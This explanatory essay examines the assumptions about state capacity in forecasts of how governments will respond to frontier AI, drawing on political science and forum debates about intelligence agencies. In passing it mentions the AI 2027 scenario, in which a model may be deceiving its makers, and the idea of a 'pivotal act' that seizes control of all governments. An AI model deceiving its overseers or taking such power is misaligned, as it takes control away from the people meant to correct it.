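# State capacity assumptions in predictions of how governments will respond to frontier AI

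## What state capacity is and how AI forecasts use it

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Political scientists use the term to explain why some governments collect taxes, keep order and run public services across their whole territory while others, with similar laws and ambitions, cannot. The idea also matters for forecasts about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building them. Anyone who predicts that governments will take over the AI companies, regulate them, race each other, or do very little has assumed something about how competent governments are, often without saying so.

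Forecasts can make very different assumptions about state capacity. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work), expects national security thinkers to grasp what AGI means for the balance of power while elected officials are still slow to see it. *The AI adoption gap*, an essay on the American government's own use of AI, assumes limited capacity and warns that without better oversight tools, officials may be unable to verify companies' claims about the testing and safety of their models. Both could be right, since a government might see the strategic importance of AI early and still have nobody who can check a laboratory's test results. A forecast therefore needs more than a single judgment of how competent the state is.

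### Capacity, will, wisdom and authority

Capacity differs from will, but the two are hard to tell apart from outside. A government that passes no AI law may be unable to enforce one or may not want one. *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman 2021), a study of how to measure state capacity, gives this as one reason to look at a state's internal resources and organisation rather than its effects on society. Judging by effects risks mistaking a decision not to use power for an inability to use it. *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy* similarly describes capacity as "latent" because a state does not always use all it has, so researchers have to infer the total from visible signs such as tax collection.

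A government with high state capacity can also use it unwisely. For example, it could take over every large data centre in a week and drive its best researchers abroad by doing so.

Legal authority is also distinct from technical expertise. An agency may have the statutory power to demand safety tests from AI companies but employ nobody who can interpret the results, or it may have the experts but lack the power to demand tests. The distinction matters for forecasting because a legislature or a president with emergency powers can grant authority in days, while hiring and training technical staff takes much longer.

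### Despotic and infrastructural power

Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, pointed out that people mean two different things when they call a state powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions a ruling elite can take without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out political decisions throughout the territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with the Red Queen, who can have anyone nearby beheaded on a whim. Her infrastructural power is weak, because she has trouble reaching anyone out of her sight. Modern states are weak in despotic power but strong in infrastructural power. They can tax income at source, which no state could do before about 1850, and enforce a decision almost anywhere in their territory within a day.

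Crossing the two dimensions gives Mann four types of state:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| Low despotic power | Feudal (medieval European states) | Bureaucratic (modern capitalist democracies) |
| High despotic power | Imperial (ancient Egypt, Rome) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

Mann adds that the two authoritarian states probably gave up some infrastructural reach in exchange for their despotic powers, and that neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. He mentions this in passing and does not measure it, but it is a useful warning against assuming that a government can get things done because it faces no open opposition.

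An American president who wanted a company to stop training a model would face both kinds of limit. Congress, the courts and the company's lawyers restrict what the president may order. Whether the order takes effect depends on inspectors, records of who owns which chips, and access to the buildings. Mann also remarks that, compared with most states in history, capitalist democracies are strong in relation to individuals and weaker groups but feeble in relation to dominant ones. The largest AI companies are among the dominant groups and most campaigners against them are not, so the same government could be weak against an AI company and strong against its critics.

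### What researchers measure

Hanson and Sigman build on Mann's concept of infrastructural power but exclude despotic power, because they consider it an aspect of regime type, not capacity. They define state capacity as the ability to perform the core functions scholars most commonly expect of a modern state: protecting it from external threats, keeping internal order, providing the basic administration and infrastructure an economy needs, and raising revenue. They derive three dimensions of capacity from these functions.

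Extractive capacity is the ability to raise revenue. It is a good indicator of the other kinds of state capacity, because a tax authority has to reach the population, keep records, employ agents it can trust and catch people who do not pay. Coercive capacity is the force needed to defend borders, contain internal threats and enforce the law. Administrative capacity is the organisation needed to develop policy, deliver services and regulate commerce. It depends on skilled officials, technical knowledge, data, monitoring and coordination between offices.

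To turn these into a number, Hanson and Sigman used Bayesian latent variable analysis, a statistical method that estimates capacity, which can't be observed directly, from many indicators that should rise and fall with it. Our World in Data's *State Capacity Index* (2023), which republishes the results, reports that they used 21 indicators and covered 1960 to 2015. The three dimensions were strongly interrelated, so a state with a high level of one tends to have high levels of the others.

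That finding might seem to license a single judgement about each country, and for comparing Denmark with Chad it probably does. It does less for AI forecasts. The estimates stop in 2015, before anyone had built a large language model. They also describe whole countries, and a strong correlation across countries is compatible with wide gaps between the agencies of any one of them. Hanson and Sigman acknowledge a line of research, going back to the sociologist Theda Skocpol, that speaks of "state capacities" in the plural for this reason. (Whether a high score predicts good performance in a crisis is a separate matter.)

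They also cite political scientist Francis Fukuyama's distinction between a state's scope, meaning how many things it tries to do, and its strength in doing them. Fukuyama considers the American state fairly limited in scope and very strong within it. Oversight of frontier AI is a recent addition to that scope, and strength in collecting income tax does not necessarily carry over to it.

### Five tasks

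For frontier AI it helps to split a government's response into five tasks:

1. Noticing: learning what the most advanced systems can do, and who is building them, early enough to act.
2. Deciding: settling on a course of action when agencies and officials disagree.
3. Mobilising resources: putting money, skilled people, chips and electricity behind that course.
4. Enforcing rules on others: making companies comply, and sometimes foreign governments too.
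5. Restraining itself: keeping the government's own leaders, agencies and armed forces within limits it has accepted, by law or by treaty.

The measured dimensions only partly cover these tasks. Extractive capacity is relevant to mobilising resources, coercive capacity is relevant to enforcement, and administrative capacity is relevant to both noticing and enforcement. None of them captures deciding very well or self-restraint at all.

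Unlike the other parts of state capacity, self-restraint can become harder as a state gains power. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies live in a "narrow corridor" between a state that dominates society and a state too weak to govern it. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, by giving officials new means of surveillance and control or by strengthening companies and other private actors until the state can no longer govern them. On this view, a government that got much better at enforcement without a matching gain in restraint would be more capable but also more dangerous.

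A government can be good at detecting violations but poor at enforcing its rules, as a small case reported by Bullock and colleagues shows. A tax department introduced a machine-learning system to detect fraudulent firms. The system identified them correctly, and inspectors who visited confirmed that the firms did not exist. But the department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for tracking the flags and acting on them. A government could similarly have excellent evaluations of AI companies' dangerous models but no office responsible for acting on a bad result.

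Dividing state capacity into tasks can confuse a lack of capacity with a lack of political will, a problem Hanson and Sigman raise against all finely divided measures. An agency may perform a task badly because politicians never cared to fund it. A government's failure to do something about AI is therefore evidence about its capacity only if a lack of will doesn't explain the failure.

### Three models of a government decision

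Of the five tasks, deciding is the one forecasters most often skip. They write that "Washington" or "Beijing" will want something and then do it. This is the unitary actor model, which treats a state as one decision-maker with consistent goals. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argued that government policy comes from a conglomerate of large organisations and political actors. His test case was the American decision to blockade Cuba in October 1962, after the Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles there. Allison found the unitary shorthand useful but warned that it hides some things while revealing others. He added two other models, and the article, published in the *American Political Science Review* in 1969, became a standard text on foreign policy.

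Suppose advisers show a president an unreleased AI model that can break into the control systems of power stations. Each model of government behavior leads to a different forecast of what happens next.

If the government behaves as a unitary actor, it compares its options (blocking the release, taking control of the model, buying exclusive access, negotiating with rival powers) and picks the one that best serves the national interest. Its agencies should act consistently, and the response should be roughly proportionate to the danger. A forecaster needs to know the country's goals and the facts of the threat to predict that response.

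In the organisational routine model, the president chooses among options that agencies developed earlier for other purposes. Export control officials propose export controls, a defence ministry proposes a contract, and an intelligence service proposes classifying the AI model and restricting who may see it. The government's response will look much like its response to the last comparable problem, and a task that no existing office is responsible for may not get done. A forecaster using this model would study budgets, procedures and standing plans more than the size of the threat.

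The bargaining model focuses on individual officials, who want different things partly because of the posts they hold. The National War College's *Theories and Models of Decision Making*, a syllabus for American officers, notes that decision-makers tend to "stand where they sit". A treasury secretary worries about markets and a national security adviser about China. The outcome depends on who is in the room, who has influence with the president and who needs a favour on some other matter, and it may be a compromise that none of them proposed. A government could respond quite differently to two equally alarming AI models six months apart because one official had resigned in between.

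It is rarely obvious which model of government fits a real event. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes the "agonising rounds of negotiation" that preceded the American administration's acceptance of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026. The company had to explain and demonstrate its classifiers, the software filters that make the model refuse dangerous requests, before officials were satisfied. A careful unitary government might have behaved this way, but so might agencies with no procedure for approving an AI model, or officials who disagreed and wore each other down. Outsiders would need records of the meetings to tell which explanation is right, and they seldom have them while a forecast is still useful.

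Scholars have both praised and criticized Allison's models. *Rethinking Allison's Models* credits him with making explicit the explanations that earlier studies of bureaucracy had left readers to guess at. Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* reviewed the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of the article and concluded that it neither explained the missile crisis nor resolved some of the first edition's conceptual problems. The models are best used as a guide to where to look for explanations, and they have no record of successful prediction.

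### The argument from competent states

One argument about AI strategy depends on all of this. It has circulated mainly on the online forums of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that includes many people who worry about AI. Its conclusion concerns a slowdown, meaning any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier AI development, from a temporary pause to a long-term limit agreed between states. In full it runs as follows:

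1. At least some parts of the state are highly competent.
2. Those parts will see the strategic value of AI and seek control over it.
3. Militaries will put AI research first.
4. Governments and militaries will resist attempts at a slowdown.
5. Opposing them is costly for those who try.
6. So people who are worried about AI should favour faster safety research over slower capabilities research, that is, over any attempt to hold back work that makes AI systems more powerful.

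The opening premise is only that competence is uneven. A weak government can contain highly capable parts, so its average performance misleads. *EA is underestimating intelligence agencies and this is dangerous*, a forum post that defends the premise, proposes that intelligence agencies are probably a mixture of more and less functional parts, with the more functional ones holding disproportionate influence over policy. An earlier post, *some basics of the hypercompetence theory of government*, had put the idea more strongly. In the discussion beneath it, the author conceded that "hypercompetent" was a poor choice of word and restated the main point as the difficulty of judging the competence of opaque systems. A critic there summarized the author's conclusion as advice to speed up AI safety and not to slow down capabilities, because lobbying for a ban might make an enemy of the "deep state".

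Each step of the argument depends on different state tasks. To see the strategic value of AI, a state has to notice it. To take control of AI, it has to decide to do so and then enforce that decision against companies. Putting AI research first requires mobilising resources. Resisting a slowdown is partly a refusal to exercise self-restraint, and making opposition costly requires enforcement against citizens. The argument also shifts between Allison's models. It begins with capable parts of a less capable state, but by the fourth premise it treats each government and military as a single actor. This shift is justified only if the capable parts can get the rest of the state to act with them.

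The premises can therefore fail separately. An excellent intelligence service could misjudge AI entirely. A government could recognize AI's value and take control of it while its generals kept spending the budget on ships and aircraft. It could also take control and then slow the work down, because it disliked surprises or had made a deal with a rival. It could resist a slowdown by ignoring its opponents, without causing them any trouble. And opposition could have real drawbacks but still be worthwhile.

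If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. The 80% is only an illustration, and a reader who is nearly certain of the early premises will get a higher total. A false premise also wouldn't make the conclusion false, since someone might prefer safety research to a slowdown for reasons unrelated to state competence.

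## Are the security services more competent than they appear?

The premise that at least some parts of the state are highly competent comes mainly from a writer who posts as trevor on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. He wrote both forum posts that defend it, and he also published the more careful one on LessWrong under a milder title, *Assessment of intelligence agency functionality is difficult yet important*. He writes mostly about how outsiders form their opinions of intelligence agencies, and much less about what the agencies have done, because nearly all of that is secret.

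### Why outsiders might underrate an intelligence agency

Much of what the public knows about working life inside an agency comes from people who have left it, and trevor points out that they are an unrepresentative group. Offices with high turnover produce more former employees and therefore more stories. In his account, corruption, infighting and bored staff drive turnover up, while valuable secrets, better managers and interesting work keep it down. Suppose an agency has two units of 1,000 people each, and a quarter of the first unit leaves every year but only one in forty of the second. Outsiders will then meet ten people from the first unit for every one from the second, even before allowing for the second unit's stricter secrecy. (These numbers are invented, but the direction of the bias is plausible.)

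He thinks people then assume the leadership resembles the junior and middling officials they have met, who are easy to meet. The capable parts of the services also hide. Agencies divide their secrets among small groups, and staff almost never accept an offer to buy a secret because they assume it probably comes from a counterintelligence colleague testing their loyalty. Looking like an incompetent bureaucrat is also good camouflage. The people at the top have survived ambitious rivals, foreign infiltration and pressure from wealthy elites, so he expects competition to have selected them for ability.

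The point about turnover is sound, but it only establishes that the sample is biased, not that the unseen units are any good. A unit can keep its staff for thirty years because the work is absorbing or because nobody can fire them, and an outsider can't tell which. The post partly acknowledges this when it says that the lack of visible output from the top of an agency could come from incompetence, or from able people who waste their talents on eliminating one another.

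A bigger problem with the argument from competition is that competition for promotion selects for whatever wins promotions, which may be skill at office politics. In the discussion under his first post, trevor himself wrote that people game the promotion process by specialising in getting rid of rivals, and that this makes it hard for any organisation to end up with competent people at the top.

Intelligence agencies have also gone through periods with hardly any selection. According to a Hoover Institution chapter on defence budgeting, the CIA had almost stopped recruiting analysts and case officers by the mid-1990s. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, was hiring no new technologists during a revolution in information technology. The agencies shrank by letting people leave voluntarily and made no targeted effort to keep the best. When agencies shrink this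 way, the people with the best offers elsewhere tend to leave first.

Reliable lie detectors would solve the problem of office politics, and trevor thinks they might be possible. A manager with one could ask everyone who does the best work, promote those people, and fire any clique that had agreed on a lie. He calls the common belief that lie detection is ineffective "unambiguously a mistake", although two sentences later he calls the matter more of a toss-up. His claim about lie detection is the least supported part of his theory. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum quoted the abstract of the paper he cited, which recommends that courts continue to exclude brain-scan lie detection until it meets the standards for a medical test. The commenter also quoted a 2016 paper on why better scanners don't help: all the methods measure something other than lying, such as emotional arousal or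 attention, and honest people get nervous too.

In the earlier discussion, trevor said that people who think the technology doesn't work shouldn't be trusted, because the military feeds disinformation even to experts in the field. If so, an expert's denial could never count against the claim that the technology works. That claim deserves no weight until somebody demonstrates a machine.

### The lost wars and the reports from Afghanistan

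One commenter on the first post objected that the American military essentially lost the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, even though both were among its top priorities. The commenter added that senior officers had uncritically accepted bogus figures from their subordinates about how well the Afghan army's training was going, so predictions of what would follow the American withdrawal were wrong. When trevor asked for further reading, the commenter had no good links and was writing from memory.

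Government auditors have since documented most of this. Congress created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) in 2008 to look for waste and fraud in American spending there. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) explains how nearly $90 billion of security assistance produced an army and police that collapsed in August 2021. From 2005 onward, the American military mostly measured inputs and outputs, which masked poor leadership and corruption. During the American troop surge, the Department of Defense changed its method of measurement five times, which made long-term progress impossible to track. The highest rating recorded during the handover to Afghan forces was "independent with advisors", although the goal was a self-sustaining force.

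Even the number of Afghan soldiers was uncertain. The Intercept (2015) reported that the Afghan government had never set up a central payroll that anyone could verify, and SIGAR later found that the American-contracted pay system could not keep out fictitious records. "Ghost soldiers", who existed only on the payroll, were profitable because inflated numbers brought in more funding, equipment and support staff, according to the military news site Task & Purpose. The Express Tribune's *Corruption, ghost soldiers and unravelling of ANDSF* puts the ghosts at up to 80% of a listed strength of 300,000, which would leave as few as 60,000 real soldiers. With payroll records this unreliable, any such figure can only be a rough guess.

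This evidence doesn't quite establish the commenter's claim that commanders encouraged lying. An officer could honestly report success by the military's measures while the force he was assessing was hollow. The incentives were bad even when nobody lied. After the Department of Defense declared money a "weapons system" in 2009, superiors often judged commanders by how much of their emergency reconstruction funds they had spent, according to SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025). In the same report, the auditors concluded that years of "confident assertions of progress" had concealed how fragile the Afghan government was.

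Intelligence in the narrow sense also went wrong. SIGAR quotes the British general Nick Carter, who recalled that the governor of Kandahar got coalition forces to attack people he wanted to get rid of by claiming they were all Taliban, "and we believed him". These attacks drove people into the insurgency.

The Department of Defense disputed some of the 2023 evaluation's conclusions. It and the State Department had also denied the auditors access to their staff, so SIGAR had to rely on the officials who would talk. But SIGAR had already made its main finding public in 2017, four years before the collapse, when it said the United States had designed a force unable to provide security nationwide. A source told The Intercept (2023) that "people had been telling the U.S. military this for years."

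SIGAR was a capable part of a less capable state. It had the right answer and published it, but could not get the rest of the government to act on it. That supports the view that competence is uneven, but it is a problem for the larger argument about AI, which depends on the capable parts steering the others.

In his reply, trevor called the two wars excellent case studies and accepted that they count against hypercompetence, since a very capable inner group would have checked how well its own forces were doing. He suggested that military bureaucracies become expert at producing numbers that satisfy whoever inspects them, and that the inner group could not send many trusted people to check because foreign agencies might compromise them. He explained military procurement failures in the same way. The commenter's examples of these were the F-35 fighter and a lawsuit that the software company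 Palantir brought against the Army.

Part of this explanation fits the Afghan record quite well, since the metrics did satisfy the people who read them. But nothing in SIGAR's findings points to an inner group that was holding its best people back. The explanation also concedes that such a group could not find out whether its own army works, so it would have trouble achieving anything through that army. Whether the group exists therefore hardly matters for forecasting what a government will do about AI.

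### What Snowden's leak revealed

The same commenter brought up Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor who leaked many of the agency's files in 2013 and found refuge in Russia, though the American government badly wanted him back. In trevor's view, this was irrelevant because Russia has its own reasons to protect prominent defectors. The commenter answered that Snowden first had to get from Hong Kong to Russia, which he did with help from WikiLeaks, and that American intelligence failed to stop him. That is a fair answer, but one failure to catch a fugitive is weak evidence about the competence of a whole intelligence service.

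The contents of the files are better evidence. A commenter on *Assessment of intelligence agency functionality is difficult yet important* recalls that they shocked the computer security industry. Specialists had speculated about individual NSA programmes, but nearly all the moderately bad possibilities turned out to be true at once. The agency had put back doors into encryption, intercepted computers in the post to add hardware, and harvested data from Google's unencrypted fibre-optic lines. It had kept almost all of this secret. The commenter also cites American spy satellites for their remarkable achievements in photography and rocketry.

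These programmes are very hard to reconcile with uniform weakness. Outsiders had no good way to know how capable the NSA was until Snowden leaked its files, which is roughly what trevor's theory would predict. The leak also exposed a limit to his account of how agencies keep secrets. Staff who suspect every buyer of being a colleague in disguise will not sell secrets, but that suspicion could not stop Snowden because he wasn't trying to sell the files.

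The long comment offers a different explanation of the mixture, one that doesn't require a hidden elite. Governments employ some of the most and some of the least competent people in the world. Good units don't spread, because large organisations can barely maintain the quality they have, let alone copy it. They most lack attention from their leaders. The commenter estimates that leaders can really pursue between zero and two goals at a time. A project that becomes one of those goals gets the best people and an exemption from ordinary routine, as the Manhattan Project did, while everything else carries on as before. The NSA did well because its intelligence reached the president's daily briefing. This earned it more money and powers, which it used to produce more intelligence.

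This is close to Allison's organisational routine model, but adds that leaders can override the routine for a goal or two. It explains how one government could tap the world's communications and not know how many Afghan soldiers it was paying. On trevor's theory, a forecaster should look for who the capable people are. On the attention theory, a forecaster should watch leaders' priorities, because a mediocre-looking government could become formidable on a subject within a year or so of its leaders making it their top priority, and would be unimpressive on it until then.

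Another commenter there accused trevor of a bad habit of identifying what a technology might be able to do and then assuming, because nobody can prove otherwise, that intelligence agencies already do it. The commenter doubted that the agencies are ahead of the online advertising industry at analysing data or influencing crowds, since advertisers work on similar problems with more money and better staff, and governments use them for much of their own analysis. In reply, trevor called these "big and broad claims" and asked for details, adding that they would save him a lot of work if true. The accusation has some force, because people have also claimed for years that a secret government AGI project must be well ahead of the public ones, and, as the long comment notes, no such project has come to light.

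### How much a failure should change the estimate

Both sides in these discussions treat failures as evidence, so it helps to work through how much evidence a failure provides. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Take two views of the American security services: that they are weak throughout (uniform weakness), and that their competence is uneven. Start by giving each view a 50% chance, and suppose the two kinds of failure have these probabilities:

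| | If uniformly weak | If unevenly competent |
|---|---|---|
| A major procurement failure | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| A lost war | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Both, if independent | 0.72 | 0.21 |

"Independent" here means that, on either view, a procurement failure doesn't change the probability of a lost war, so the bottom row is the product of the two above it. Because the two views started out equally probable, the new probability of uniform weakness is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.21), or about 77%.

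Nearly all of that movement comes from the war. The procurement failure alone would raise uniform weakness from 50% to only 56%, while the lost war alone would raise it to 73%. The size of each change depends on the ratio of the two probabilities in the row, which is about 1.3 for procurement (0.9 to 0.7) and about 2.7 for the war (0.8 to 0.3). A late and overpriced aircraft is nearly as likely in a government with brilliant intelligence units as in one without, so reading about it should hardly change anyone's mind. It would take about four independent procurement failures to match one lost war, and repeated exposés of the same aircraft count as only one failure.

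The two failures may well not be independent, since the same poor planning could have caused both. With these numbers, this changes the result surprisingly little. It stays between about 71% and 79% if a procurement failure makes a lost war more likely on one view or on both.

The figure of 0.3 for a lost war matters more. It implies that a state with highly capable parts would usually have won. Several former senior officials told SIGAR that the United States might never have been able to meet its ambitious standards for success in Afghanistan, whatever its strategy or spending. If the war was that hard, even a government with excellent parts would probably have lost it. Raising the 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the probability of uniform weakness from 77% to 63%.

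A disclosure like Snowden's can reverse this conclusion. Suppose the chance of a leak exposing a large, well-run programme that almost nobody knew about is 0.1 if the services are uniformly weak and 0.5 if competence is uneven. Adding this observation to the original two failures lowers the probability of uniform weakness from 77% to about 41%. A sceptic might reasonably put the 0.1 higher, but it is hard to see how it could come close to 0.5.

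The evidence is also lopsided, because journalists and auditors publicise failures while agencies classify their successes. The public record is therefore likely to show many failures and few successes whether or not the agencies are competent. Some of the reported failures may not have been failures. An insider interviewed by Statecraft rejected the common charge that American intelligence missed the fall of the Egyptian president Hosni Mubarak, saying that analysts knew he was hanging on by a thread but could not predict the day. Insiders have an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders can rarely check.

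### Could anything prove the theory wrong?

Critics also charged that no observation could count against trevor's theory. Under the theory, an agency that looks capable is capable, and one that looks hopeless may be hiding or holding its best people in reserve. One commenter argued that, by its own logic, the theory could be propaganda from the secret networks it describes, because believing that such networks are dangerous leads people to avoid opposing them, which protects the networks' interests without using any of their resources.

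He admitted that falsifiability was a serious problem and replied that the evidence for incompetence is weak too. He retreated from "hypercompetent" to the claim that opaque systems are hard to judge, which is much easier to defend but doesn't support the same conclusions. If nobody can tell how competent the top of an intelligence agency is, that justifies wide uncertainty, not an expectation that the agency will be good at spotting the importance of AI or at anything else in particular.

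The competence of these agencies is difficult but possible to judge. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, by Friedman and Zeckhauser, reports that many scholars and officials think critics of American intelligence generalise from a handful of cases. Nobody can say whether the critics do this, because the agencies do not systematically score their own estimates, although Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that they could. Riehle's *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* examines three tests that agencies have used, and finds all of them imperfect: whether the analysis met professional standards, whether it was accurate, and whether it made a difference to a decision-maker. A careless analyst can be right by luck, and a good warning can look false afterwards because somebody acted on it.

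A scored record would still help separate the two views if it covered individual offices over many years. If competence is uneven, some offices should repeatedly beat well-informed outsiders, and the gap between the best and worst offices should last. If weakness is uniform, this year's best office should be no more likely than any other to do well next year. Declassified archives could provide a similar test for technical projects if historians sampled them without favoring the famous ones.

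The modest version of the premise is probably true. The NSA files alone make it hard to argue that American intelligence was weak throughout. The claim that its capable parts have disproportionate influence over policy is much less certain. The president listened to the NSA while the Pentagon did not listen to SIGAR, and two cases are too few to show which is typical. To test influence, a researcher would have to find cases where a capable office disagreed with the rest of the government and see who prevailed.

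The best evidence is also getting old, since Snowden's files describe the NSA of 2013 and earlier. Treverton, a former chair of the US National Intelligence Council, has since written that the president ignores or dismisses intelligence that conflicts with his whims, that allies such as Britain have stopped sharing some intelligence with the US, and that the damage will take a generation to repair. Treverton opposes the administration and was writing an opinion piece, but if he is even partly right, an agency could keep all its technical skill and still have less effect on government decisions because the president ignores its work.

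## Would capable governments notice advanced AI and take control of it?

The argument's second premise is that the competent parts of the state will recognise AI's strategic value and seek control over it. This premise needs its own evidence, because a capable agency can still overlook something important, or see it and fail to act. Forecasters also often treat evidence of attention, formal authority or actual control as evidence of all three, though each can exist without the others. An official may follow AI closely but have no legal power over the companies that build it, and a government without legal power may still get its way because a company would rather comply than risk the consequences of refusing.

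### Forecasts of a government takeover

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) makes the boldest forecast. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the American national security state would recognise the significance of AGI around 2026 or 2027, and that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected the companies to agree, more or less voluntarily, to work with the government as defence contractors do, rather than soldiers seizing their laboratories. The core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. To do this in a couple of years, the state would have to notice early, settle its internal disagreements and mobilise resources on a scale reminiscent of the Manhattan Project.

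*AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes a more hesitant government. Officials learn most of what they know from the leading company, called OpenBrain. After Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models, some officials want to nationalise the company, but the president only tightens the security terms in the company's defence contract. The government joins a committee to oversee OpenBrain after somebody leaks evidence that its newest model may be deceiving its makers. This requires much less competence than Aschenbrenner's project does, but it does require one company to be so far ahead that the government can control the frontier through that company alone.

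The forum essay in which national security thinkers see the stakes before politicians do describes an even quieter approach. A couple of officials visit each leading laboratory and unofficially ask to follow its progress, adding that nobody wants the circus of involving Congress. Existing laws on exporting military technology would make it unwise to refuse, so a few curious officials and a believable legal threat would be enough to start. Informal monitoring could then grow into control as AGI came to look imminent, although the essay leaves open whether that would happen in time.

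The same essay notes that governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and missile technology moderately, but failed to control cryptography. Which of these AI resembles matters for all the forecasts. Leicht thinks encryption escaped because the technology was too hard to contain, while frontier AI depends on large data centres, nervous investors and the government's goodwill. A government that had gained control could also use the best AI systems to monitor everyone else's chips and software. This argument seems right for the most advanced models but is less convincing for older capabilities, since Leicht himself expects today's dangerous abilities to reach open models on ordinary hardware unless somebody intervenes.

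The post *AI Researchers Don't Understand the State* argues that people who work on AI tend to picture the future as a game between companies, with governments playing little part. Some join a company because they want the "good guys" to win. But winning would not be enough, because another developer could release a dangerous system a month later. The winner would have to perform a "pivotal act", a step that stops everyone else on Earth from building AI irresponsibly, and that would amount to gaining control of every government. The post asks why governments would let a company do this.

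Governments would surely not want to lose power to an AI company. But the argument that they would take control of advanced AI also depends on their ability to notice the danger in time and to stop the company once they do. A government that understood the danger even a week too late would be unable to intervene.

Of the forecast forms of government control, soft nationalisation requires the least state capacity, because it can happen without anyone planning it. Under soft nationalisation, the government controls AI companies through contracts, security rules and access restrictions, without taking ownership. The research group Convergence Analysis argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that the American government would probably add such controls piece by piece as its security concerns grew. Leicht describes a similar process in which officials overreach after a scare, critics defeat the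 measure, and a weaker version remains in force.

| Forecast | What the government does | What it must be good at |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Brings the leading laboratories into a secure national project | Deciding and mobilising resources very quickly |
| *AI 2027* | Tightens a contract, then joins the leading company's oversight | Deciding under pressure with information from the company |
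| The essay on unofficial visits | Monitors informally, then invokes existing law | Noticing early |
| *AI Researchers Don't Understand the State* | Refuses to let a company take over | Noticing in time and enforcing against a very powerful company |
| Leicht | Adds restrictions after each scare | Reacting, with little planning |

A government might easily manage Leicht's process even if it would fail badly at Aschenbrenner's project. Creeping restrictions are therefore only weak evidence that a national project will follow.

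### Why governments left the AI companies alone

If states are alert to new sources of power, their long inaction on AI needs explaining. For years, companies said openly that they were trying to build AGI, and governments treated them much like any other technology firms. One forum writer compared this with a company announcing that it was building a private nuclear arsenal, or software that could break into any computer. Officials would presumably have contacted such a company almost immediately.

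The writer suspected that governments dismissed talk of AGI as marketing. Others suggested that governments were incompetent, or that AGI would arrive too gradually to give one company a dominant position. A reader pointed out that other companies' ambitious plans had not caused much alarm in government either. SpaceX planned to settle Mars, cryptocurrency companies wanted to replace national currencies, and fusion companies promised almost limitless energy. Another reader replied that officials did deal with the parts of these plans that already affected them, such as rocket launches and tax evasion, and reasonably ignored the rest.

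This policy is sensible if most grand announcements come to nothing, and it does the government little harm until one of them comes true. The list of things governments neglected also included pandemic preparedness, even though COVID had just made the danger obvious and many remedies needed no risky breakthroughs. The reader who had defended officials over SpaceX and cryptocurrency attributed this neglect to plain incompetence.

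Officials who ignored AGI because they did not believe in it would probably change course quickly once a product made disbelief difficult, whereas those who ignored it because their agencies could not absorb new information would probably carry on much as before. Events in 2026 favour disbelief as the explanation, at least in the United States. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) traces an order that President Trump signed in June largely to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities far better than people could. The administration had preferred to leave AI developers alone, but it was now asking to see their models before release.

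### Sleepwalk bias and the opposite mistake

Stefan Schubert called the mistake of ignoring such reactions "sleepwalk bias" in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). It is the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a bad outcome they can see coming. His examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert revolution, forecasts of environmental ruin, and the Y2K problem, where programmers corrected old date formats in time to prevent widespread failures. A warning can also defeat itself, because people who believe it act to prevent what it predicts.

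Matthew Barnett applied the idea to AI in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023). Many stories about AI catastrophe assume that society notices too late or does little. Barnett thought there were already clear signs that this was wrong, such as the broad executive order on AI safety that President Biden had just signed. He expected substantial regulation by default, so he wanted people worried about AI to spend less effort on making regulation happen and more on making it good.

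The objection to Barnett's evidence is that an early reaction may not last. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Yet less than eighteen months later, his own administration was demanding early access to models, roughly as someone guarding against sleepwalk bias would have predicted. A forecaster would have been wrong to treat Biden's order as permanent or its revocation as the end of American interest in AI safety.

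Y2K was also an easy case. People knew the date of the problem years in advance, the fix was tedious but well understood, and each company had its own reasons to apply it. Suppose, for illustration, that a government needs six months to get from its first alarm to working controls. It would have time to spare if the danger built visibly for two years, but the same government would be too late if an AI system went from an internal test to serious harm in three months. Schubert's list also includes only disasters that did not happen, and it would be less encouraging if it included the outbreak of war in 1914.

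A government that notices AI will not necessarily respond promptly and coherently to the whole problem. The US government's reaction to the AI model Mythos was fast but narrow. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi, quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that "the Mythos moment is really a cyber moment". Zvi complains that officials treated the hacking threat as a unique event when other dangerous capabilities would follow.

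He may be asking too much, because a government can reasonably start with the immediate danger. But the premise concerns AI's strategic value, and a government can be alarmed about hackers without planning to control the technology that decides the balance of power.

### What simulation exercises can show

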